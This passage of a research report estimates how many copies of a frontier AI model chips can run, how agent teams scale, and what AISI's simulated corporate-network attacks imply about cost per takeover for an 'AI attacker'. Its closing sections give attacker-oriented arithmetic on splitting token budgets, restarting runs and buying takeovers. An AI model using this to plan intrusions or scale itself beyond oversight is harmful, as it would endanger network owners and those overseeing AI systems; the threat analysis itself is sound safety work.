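For Llama 3 70B, less than doubling the speed multiplies the cost by about 260. The penalty is smaller just below top speed, because a dozen copies could probably share the chips with little slowdown, cutting the cost roughly twelvefold. The last few tokens per second are still very expensive.

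Customers pay more for speed. Erdil's model matched the speeds on sale if customers valued a token in proportion to about the cube of its speed, which makes a token delivered twice as fast worth about eight times as much. But these customers are mostly people waiting for an answer, and some of an AI attacker's tasks would be less urgent.

The market data in the paper come from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services. In 2024 the fastest service running Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips generated about 150 tokens a second, about 18 times human thinking speed by Epoch AI's measure, and charged 90 cents per million tokens. The smaller Llama 3 8B ran at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens.

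Specialised chips run AI models faster. Groq's chips store a model's weights in on-chip memory, which they can read at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as fast as an H100. Groq's service was only two to three times faster than the best service on Nvidia chips, because faster memory doesn't reduce the delays between chips. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so storing Llama 3 70B at 8 bits takes about 300 of them.

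Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single chip the size of a silicon wafer. The compute forecast in AI 2027 lists it with 44 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, and a price of $2 million to $3 million. A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would fill about 114 of these chips, which would cost $230 million to $340 million, not counting memory for contexts. Chips like these suit small models that have to be fast, but they are a poor way to run many copies of a large model.

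Individual copies run only slightly faster on each new generation of ordinary chips. Erdil estimates that across three generations of Nvidia chips, speed at a given cost per token rose about 25 percent per generation. Chip fleets have been growing much faster, so unless hardware changes, an AI workforce will grow mainly by adding copies.

### Four hundred thousand copies or one thousand

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025, worked out both ends of the trade-off for a model that a leading company might use to automate its research in early 2027. He assumed 10 trillion weights, and a specialised chip that the company would design itself. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it reads at 720 terabytes a second, 200 times as fast as an H100. It does the arithmetic of 100 H100s and costs $600,000. With 1,000 such chips, the slow setting works like this:

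1. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 terabytes on each chip. After a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, 11 terabytes are left for contexts.
2. Each copy has a context of 20,000 tokens, for which the forecast allows 25 gigabytes. That gives 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in all.
3. For every round of tokens, the chip reads the weights and all the contexts, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes a second, it manages 45 rounds a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

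In the fast setting, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. They read 5.3 terabytes per round at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, which gives each copy 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 such groups, which together run 1,000 copies.

Each fast copy runs 30 times as fast as a slow one, but there are 440 times fewer of them. Total output therefore falls about 15-fold, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. AI 2027 puts human thinking at 10 words a second, somewhat faster than Epoch AI does. By that estimate, the slow copies run at about three times human speed and the fast ones at about a hundred times.

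### Longer contexts

The 25 gigabytes per copy is much less than the stated dimensions imply. The model has 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers, so a context of 20,000 tokens produces 250 billion numbers for the keys and as many for the values. At 4 bits each, they take 250 gigabytes in total. The forecast must therefore assume that the cache is about ten times smaller than in the plainest design, although Dean does not state this. The assumption is reasonable, since Mistral Large 2 shares each set of keys and values among 12 attention heads.

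The assumed context of 20,000 tokens is harder to accept. That is about 15,000 words, and an agent working for hours on a large program or network can fill it quickly with files and command output. With 200,000 tokens, each copy would need 250 gigabytes even after compression, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip, or 44,000 on all 1,000 chips. Each would still write 45 tokens a second, so total output would fall tenfold, to about 2 million tokens a second.

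Long contexts slow the fast setting relatively little. Ten copies with 200,000 tokens each add 2.5 terabytes to the 5 terabytes of weights, and the speed drops from 1,350 to 960 tokens a second. The 1,000 fast copies would then produce about 1 million tokens a second, half as much as the 44,000 slow copies, up from a fifteenth. For agents with long memories, running slowly saves much less than the headline figures suggest, so an owner would have more reason to choose speed.

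### Arithmetic and delays

Dean based the calculation on memory speed because it usually limits how fast a model writes text. But at 440 copies per chip, arithmetic becomes the limit. With two operations per weight, a model with 10 trillion weights needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per token, so 19.8 million tokens a second would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The 1,000 chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which can do at most 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half of what the slow setting needs. Chips that handled 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones could just reach it if they ran at full capacity all the time.

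In the same forecast, Dean assumes that OpenAI uses only 10 percent of its chips' capacity when serving customers. A company running its own agents could probably use more, because it wouldn't have to wait for customers' requests. But even at 30 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 1,000 chips would produce 3 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 67,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, compared with 440,000 in the forecast.

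The trade-off depends heavily on the size of the model. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 needs 33 to 200 times fewer operations per token than Dean's model. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This saves arithmetic, and it also saves memory reading, though mostly in small batches. By Erdil's formula, a model that uses an eighth of its experts per token would read about three quarters of them for a batch of ten copies and nearly all of them for a batch of 440. The design therefore slightly favours fast copies, which run in small batches.

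The fast setting has a different weakness, the delays between chips. A model with 250 layers and four exchanges between chips per layer needs 1,000 exchanges per token. Generating 1,350 tokens a second would leave 0.74 milliseconds per token, or 0.74 microseconds per exchange, even if reading memory took no time. Erdil assumes that one message between chips takes a microsecond, and that starting an exchange with Nvidia's standard software takes nearly 7 microseconds.

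Putting Dean's chip into Erdil's simplified formula gives a top speed of about 270 tokens a second, with three or four chips per model. Speculative decoding might raise that to around 500. These estimates are generous because they ignore delays inside a device with the silicon of 60 H100s. Dean said the 1,350 figure depended on connections fast enough to remove the bottleneck, and was fairly confident that delays would not change the overall trade-off much. On chips that resemble today's, a copy of a model this large looks unlikely to run at a hundred times human speed, but twenty times, or about 270 tokens a second, looks possible.

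### The chips in the forecast and the chips since

Dean's forecast of chip numbers has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100 equivalents to be available worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later put cumulative sales at about 20 million. He expected the leading company to average 1 million over 2025 and 4 million over 2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is consistent with that growth.

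The type of chip is a riskier assumption. Dean expected AI systems to help design the specialised chip in 2027. As evidence that companies were moving towards such chips, he cited OpenAI's hiring of Google chip designers and its plans for a first chip of its own. If a company spent the same $600 million on the best Nvidia chips he expected that year, it would get a sixth of the memory speed and about a quarter of the memory, and its workforce would be correspondingly smaller.

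### How the scenario uses the numbers

The forecast uses these calculations in a table for 2027, in which the leading company spends 6 percent of its computing power on running research agents. The table's copy counts and speeds fall between the two extremes. Its figure for early 2027, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, follows from the same memory calculation if every four chips share one model and serve 300 copies. It also has the same problem of requiring more arithmetic than the chips can do, in this case 1.7 times their 8-bit peak.

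The story in AI 2027 has fewer, faster copies than the table. The multiples of human speed below assume a human speed of 10 words a second and 0.75 words per token.

| Where the figure appears | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Multiple of human speed | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast table, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 69 million |
| Scenario, March 2027 | 200,000 | 400 | 30 | 80 million |
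| Forecast table, third quarter of 2027 | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | 180 million |
| Scenario, September 2027 | 300,000 | 667 | 50 | 200 million |
| Forecast table, fourth quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 258 million |
| Forecast summary, end of 2027 | 1,000,000 | 667 | 50 | 667 million |

In March and September, the story's totals are close to the table's, so the differences could reflect a choice to run fewer copies faster. The forecast's summary, however, gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, which exceeds the table's fourth-quarter figures in both number and speed. The summary and the table both use 6 percent of the company's computing power, so these can't be different settings of the same chips. In the forecast, the model shrinks to 2 trillion weights by the end of 2027 with no loss of ability. At that size, the table's figures would take about half of the chips' peak arithmetic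 and the summary's would take 1.3 times the peak, so the table is the safer source.

The conversion from copies to workers is imprecise too. In the scenario, 200,000 copies in March 2027 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times, or four copies per programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, give about eight copies per programmer in a footnote, which would make the 200,000 copies equivalent to 25,000 programmers.

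Even in the scenario, this workforce doesn't speed up research in proportion to its size. The 50,000 programmers only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because some of the work still needs human judgement and each extra programmer adds less than the last. By September the company has 300,000 copies of a model that surpasses every human at AI research, and each works at 50 times human speed, doing about a year of work every week. Together they make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, roughly the speed advantage of a single copy, because they spend much of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments. Dean expected companies to give slightly more weight to speed from 2028, as each additional copy became less useful.

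## Experiments on agents working in parallel

The estimates so far divide the available computing power by the amount one copy uses, which assumes that a thousand copies do a thousand times as much work as one. Researchers have tested this assumption on a smaller scale by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. The team can split the task into parts, or each agent can attempt the whole task and the owner can keep the best result. A simple formula describes the limit of each approach.

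### Splitting one task

Some steps of a task can't begin until others have finished. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how this limits a machine with many processors, and the same law applies to agents. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel and N copies share it, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

As the number of copies, N, grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

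| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Speedup with 10 copies | Speedup with 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Under Amdahl's law, a thousand copies can finish a task 500 times as fast as one copy only if at least 99.9 percent of the work can run in parallel. The law limits speed, not total output, because a waiting copy produces no tokens and its owner can use the chips for something else.

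Amdahl's formula is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the effort of working together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Brooks's law from software engineering, which says that communication grows with the square of the number of people on a project. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand form about 500,000. The paper also cites Gustafson's law, which says that extra workers can do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. This is more encouraging for the owner of a large fleet, whose many copies could, for example, scan separate computers for weaknesses.

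*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the speedups of agent teams with Amdahl's law. Teams running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash wrote a library of mathematical functions, built a data analysis pipeline and drew graphics in code. Each task came in three versions, with 90, 50 or 20 percent of the work able to run in parallel, and each team ran every version five times. Larger teams generally gained more speed on the highly parallel versions, as the law predicts, though the results varied by model. The experimenters assigned the parts in advance, so the agents did not have to divide the task themselves, which may be the harder part of the job.

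### Software teams of up to 1,024 agents

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) ran much larger teams and let them divide the work themselves. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents can run the original program but can't read its code, and hidden tests check whether the new version behaves the same. The researchers chose the five tasks on which leading models did worst, including the PHP programming language and the document converter pandoc. Every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each team had six hours and no internet access.

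The team had no leader. Each agent received the same instructions apart from its own number, chose a piece of work, announced it on a shared log, and merged its finished code into a common copy. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so that the agents would not all claim the same work. This schedule makes it possible to calculate each team's hours of agent time.

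| Agents | Agent-hours (calculated) | Tests passed, mean of five tasks | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 48 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 190 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 700 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | 4,800 | not run | 55.06% |

On pandoc, 128 agents used more than 100 times as much agent time as one agent and passed 50% more tests. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 took seven times as much agent time and raised the share of tests passed by 4 percentage points. These gains are far from proportional to the agent time, even allowing for the fact that test scores are an imperfect measure of work, because the last tests to pass are usually the hardest. A thousand human programmers would also struggle to organise themselves in six hours. Zhan and colleagues report no costs. They also report no repeat runs, so the 4-point gain could be partly chance.

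Large teams had a clearer advantage in speed. On pandoc, the 128-agent team had passed 30 percent of the tests within half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The 32-agent team reached 30 percent by 60 minutes and the 8-agent team by 90 minutes, while the single agent had not reached it after two hours. For an attacker who has to finish before a defender reacts, speed might matter more than the final score.

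The agents also organised themselves more elaborately in larger teams. With eight, they agreed on how their parts of a program should fit together and then wrote them separately. With 128, they chose reviewers who had worked on similar code before. With 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work, and an agent that needed help asked a few of these and took the first to reply. To limit how much agents had to read, Zhan and colleagues capped most log entries at 100 characters. An agent that opened the log saw at most the latest 2,000 entries, about two per agent in the largest team, but could search older ones.

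*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a smaller but more thorough study, covered all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A lead agent gave work to other agents and combined their results. Teams with four or five workers beat a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and made two to seven times as many tool calls. Most also took longer, because the lead often waited for its workers. When the lead could carry on while its workers ran, the team finished sooner but scored about 6 points lower, since the lead sometimes acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. Instructing the lead to collect every report first eliminated this loss.

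Samway and colleagues then tried using workers at only one stage of the task. Workers were most useful when they explored the original program before anyone wrote code. Using them only at that stage matched the score of a team with workers at every stage, at half the cost. The score also kept improving as more explorers were added. With two, the team did 3.2 percent better than a single agent, and with sixteen it did 7.1 percent better. Using more than four workers to write or test code brought no further improvement. Extra writers split the program into more files for the lead to put together, and extra testers found little new.

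The exploring workers could also be much cheaper models than the lead. Sixteen copies of the small GPT-5.6 Luna, led by Sol, scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70 percent less. But when the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra led Luna workers, the team scored 10.3 percent lower than Sol working alone. Many weak copies therefore could not replace one strong copy, at least at these team sizes.

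Letting the agents message one another didn't help either. Most messages went from workers to the lead, which would have received their reports anyway, and teams of Luna scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower when they could send messages. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their system gave agents no particular reason to send them, so this result may be weak evidence about teams whose work depends on communication.

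In a third software experiment, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Token use does not measure quality, so this result does not show which team size produced the best applications.

### Giving one agent the same budget

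These comparisons all give the larger team more compute, so they can't separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of the extra compute. To separate the two, an experiment has to give the single agent as much compute as the whole team.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested 260 combinations in all. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they debated, reported to a lead agent, or did both. The single agent got more rounds of work to make up for working alone.

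| Tasks | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis improved because a lead agent could send others to read regulatory filings, news and company data at the same time, while a single agent read them in order and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. Teams did worse on the Minecraft tasks because the work did not need dividing. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and finishes in three steps. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check which blocks were available, although every agent could see them, so two of the three agents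 did unnecessary work.

Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, teams will stop helping on a growing number of existing tasks, though harder tasks will take their place. The 45 percent threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks each.

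*PACE* (2026), which pools results from earlier studies, reaches a similar conclusion. Teams beat a single agent's single quick answer in only 37 percent of 358 comparisons. In experiments that gave both sides the same thinking budget, single agents matched or beat groups that debated once that budget reached 500 tokens. In one of the pooled studies, by Tran and Kiela, teams were ahead at 100 tokens, but only because the single agent ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six ready-made team designs with one agent on ten sets of reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks. Overall, one design scored 3 points higher than the single agent, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower.

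Results are very different when the budgets are not matched. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a copy of Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. Asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its members and found the answers, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic said that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the differences in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

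This distinction matters less to an attacker with plenty of computing power than to a company watching its costs. A single agent can use only so many tokens before its context fills up or its time runs out, and adding agents lets the attacker use more. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), sixteen copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 65.3 percent of a set of web research questions, compared with 38.1 percent for one copy. A team of eight took only about 5.4 times as many turns as one agent, because each member had less to do. On software repair, the same system stopped improving beyond eight agents.

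### Which tasks divide well

In these studies, teams of agents did best at gathering information from many places at once, as in reading company filings, searching the web or probing an unfamiliar program. In such tasks, each agent's findings are useful whatever the others find, and a lead agent can combine them by reading short reports. Teams did worst when each step changed the situation for the next, as in Minecraft, or when the parts of the work had to fit together closely.

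How well software work divides among agents can depend on how much of the plan already exists. Samway and colleagues also tested a set of 16 smaller projects where agents received an outline of the program in advance. The agents that wrote code were the most useful, because the outline already divided the work. *CooperBench* (2026) tested the harder case, in which two agents each add a feature to the same program and their changes can conflict. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features.

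Some of these failures come from how people set up the teams. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 ways in which they failed, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes. In several, agents misunderstood one another or pursued conflicting aims, and in others nobody properly checked the result. In an earlier version of the study, giving agents clearer roles and better direction was not enough to solve the problem, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough either, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group.

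Kim and colleagues also found that errors spread much less when a lead agent checked the work. They estimated that errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately and about 4-fold in teams with a lead agent. But a lead agent's limited context restricts how many reports it can read, so Zhan and colleagues did not use one.

The evidence about thousands of agents comes almost entirely from one run on one task. CooperBench used pairs, Samway and colleagues stopped at 16 workers, and most of the other experiments had similar numbers. In all these experiments, people built the agents' communication channels, told the agents to cooperate, and gave them a few hours at most on a problem with no active defender. A thousand agents working for weeks might settle into better habits, or their misunderstandings might accumulate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent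 systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact at scale.

The older results may also understate what later models can do together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions. The 2026 results for GPT-5.6 don't settle whether this has happened. Its teams beat single agents but used far more computing power, and no study here compared a GPT-5.6 team with a single agent given the same amount.

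### Trying the whole task many times

Copies that each attempt the whole task don't need to cooperate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 99.5 percent of the time. A large workforce would therefore be very powerful even if each copy were unreliable. This advantage depends on being able to tell which attempt succeeded, but that is often easy in hacking, where a password or a piece of attack code either gives access or doesn't.

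The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose a model can't do 30 percent of a set of tasks at all and succeeds about 14 percent of the time on the rest, so its average success rate is still about 10 percent. After 50 attempts at each task, it will have completed almost exactly 70 percent of them, and even a million attempts would not raise that above 70 percent. In the most extreme case, a model always succeeds at a tenth of the tasks and never at the others, so a second attempt adds nothing. Both of these models, and the one with independent attempts, would score about 10 percent on a test that allowed one attempt per task. An ordinary test score therefore can't show how much a thousand copies would add, and researchers have to run the same task repeatedly to find out.

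The Ringelmann effect is the finding that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. The method uses two numbers, one of which shows whether that count keeps rising as the team grows or levels off at a ceiling. A team's owner could try to raise the ceiling by mixing different models, but this would be difficult for an AI system that had only its own weights to copy.

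### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

A test on open mathematical problems shows these limits in practice. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a wrong answer could not pass as correct. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

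A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's attempts cost nearly twice the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the testers used those of an older model. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third problem that Astra had solved for $405.

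They then ran Astra on the problems again, with larger budgets and some changes to its setup. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra often solved a problem again after solving it once, but it made no recorded progress on the great majority of problems, however often it tried. Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, or about 7 percent. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the successes would have spread over about 13 different problems instead of 5. The comparison is rough, since the attempts had different budgets and Adamczewski and Bloom did not choose the number of repeats systematically, but the gap is large. Bloom's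 first impression of the repeated solutions was that the six for problem 74 used three distinct arguments and the two for problem 1 used the same one.

The 172 failures don't show that Astra can't solve the other 56 problems. If it had a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, there would be about an 18 percent chance that all 172 failed. At that rate, it would need about 69 attempts to have an even chance of solving a given problem, which would cost about $38,000 at roughly $550 an attempt. A company could easily afford that for a problem it cared about, but nobody can tell from three or four failures whether the chance of success is 1 percent or zero.

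By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the list kept in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Twelve problems that Astra had not solved in Epoch AI's tests were therefore solved within two months, which suggests that the obstacle was the model, its budget or the need to write every proof in Lean, and not the problems themselves.

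Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all Astra's attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The run actually cost about $36,000, because its failed attempts used at least $545 each. In that run Astra solved three problems, counting one that went over budget, at about $12,000 each. The remaining $184,000 or more added only two, at over $90,000 each, although some of it went on solving the same problems again. An attacker who would be satisfied with any of a thousand targets could try each one once and pay something like $12,000 per success. One who needed a particular target would have to keep paying for repeat attempts without knowing whether any of them could work.

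## Simulated network attacks with larger computing budgets

Taking control of a company's network requires a long series of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Extra copies of an AI can do little to shorten the series, so an attacker with spare computing power would mainly use it to let one copy work for longer or to repeat the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run experiments on simulated networks that are relevant to both approaches.

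### The 32-step network

AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling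 Tower", a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, by the same May count. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gave 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Such differences mean little with only ten runs. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10, so the newer Mythos Preview may not have been twice as reliable as the older one.

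In July AISI added two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it came out in September 2025.

Newer models have improved on similar tests. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, runs a set of complete simulated attacks called CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent of runs, Mythos Preview finished 29.2 percent, and Mythos 5, which came out in June, finished 36.7 percent.

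### More tokens for one copy

A longer run helps only if the model can keep track of what it has already done. In AISI's tests, when a model's context is filling up, it summarizes the earlier part and continues from the summary, so a run can go far beyond the length of a single context.

Until late 2025 larger budgets made little difference, because most models soon got stuck. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and Irregular in March 2026, showed that this was changing. AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on short hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

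AISI later measured the gain by how long hacking tasks take a person. According to its *More compute, more capability*, when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. Most of the human times are experts' estimates rather than timed attempts.

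AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The figure for a week looks high compared with the simulation "The Last Ones", which represents 20 hours of work. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and at 30 million tokens for 20 hours, a 40-hour week would take only about 60 million.

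Whether scores level off as the token budget grows depends on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out. On the short exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million, while Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps in most runs.

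### One long run or several

More computing power might still have helped Mythos Preview after its results levelled off, if it had been spent on new runs. The average had little room to rise once more than half of the runs had finished, and the remaining runs seem to have got stuck in ways that more tokens didn't fix. A new run might have avoided the problem. If each run has a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent with two independent runs and 99 percent with five. Six successes on the same network also show that the model could do the task, which failed attempts on an unsolved mathematical problem can't show.

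An attacker who splits a fixed token budget among too many copies could fail at a task that a single copy with the whole budget would complete. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but all ten would almost certainly fail on "The Last Ones", because no model has finished it with fewer than 30 million.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off directly, but not on hacking. The closest benchmark they used was TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. With 10 million tokens in total, one long run solved 65.7 percent of the tasks, and ten runs of 1 million each solved 72.0 percent, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The single run did better when the total was less than about 5 million. The benefit of splitting has been shrinking with newer models, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one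 long one.

Very long runs also waste tokens. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget per run grows, because fewer runs stop just short of a solution. Past a certain budget it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. An attacker would do best to abandon a run near that budget and start another.

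Runs can also build on earlier progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that used what a different model had already achieved on the same system, which saved time and money. AISI's runs are separate, so its results may understate what several copies could do if each continued where the last one stopped.

### What a run costs and what a budget buys

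At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Opus run averages about 85 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $10 per million for GPT-5's output, so most of the 100 million tokens are probably context that the model re-reads at a low price.

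If all 100 million tokens counted as work, an eight-hour day would take 40 million, 5 to 50 times what GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks. METR (2026) points out in a July note that comparing agents with people requires a common unit, such as dollars.

AISI's price comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview, the model that finished most often. If its runs cost as much as Opus 4.6's, ten runs would cost $850 and produce six takeovers, or about $142 per takeover. That is about $7 per hour of expert work, close to Milkweed's figure of about $6 for software tasks. A human expert paid $50 to $100 an hour would cost $1,000 to $2,000 for the same 20 hours of work. Mythos Preview would be cheaper than the expert unless its tokens cost more than about 7 to 14 times as much as Opus 4.6's.

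The table applies these figures to the budgets in RAND's scale of attackers. It assumes that 6 in 10 runs succeed and that human experts, at $100 an hour, always succeed.

| Budget | Runs at $85 | Takeovers at $85 a run | Takeovers at $850 a run | Takeovers by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (amateur) | 12 | 7 | 0 or 1 | half of one |
| $10,000 (lone professional) | 118 | 71 | 7 | 5 |
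| $1 million (criminal syndicate) | 11,800 | 7,100 | 710 | 500 |

At the lower price, the criminal syndicate's budget would buy about 140,000 hours of expert work, or 70 working years. But AISI gave its models a connection to the victim's network at the start, whereas an attacker would have to obtain one for each of the 7,100 takeovers. The calculation also assumes that all 7,100 networks are as weakly protected as the simulated one. People may do relatively better on harder networks, since METR's note assumes that on most tasks today the returns to extra spending diminish faster for agents than for people.

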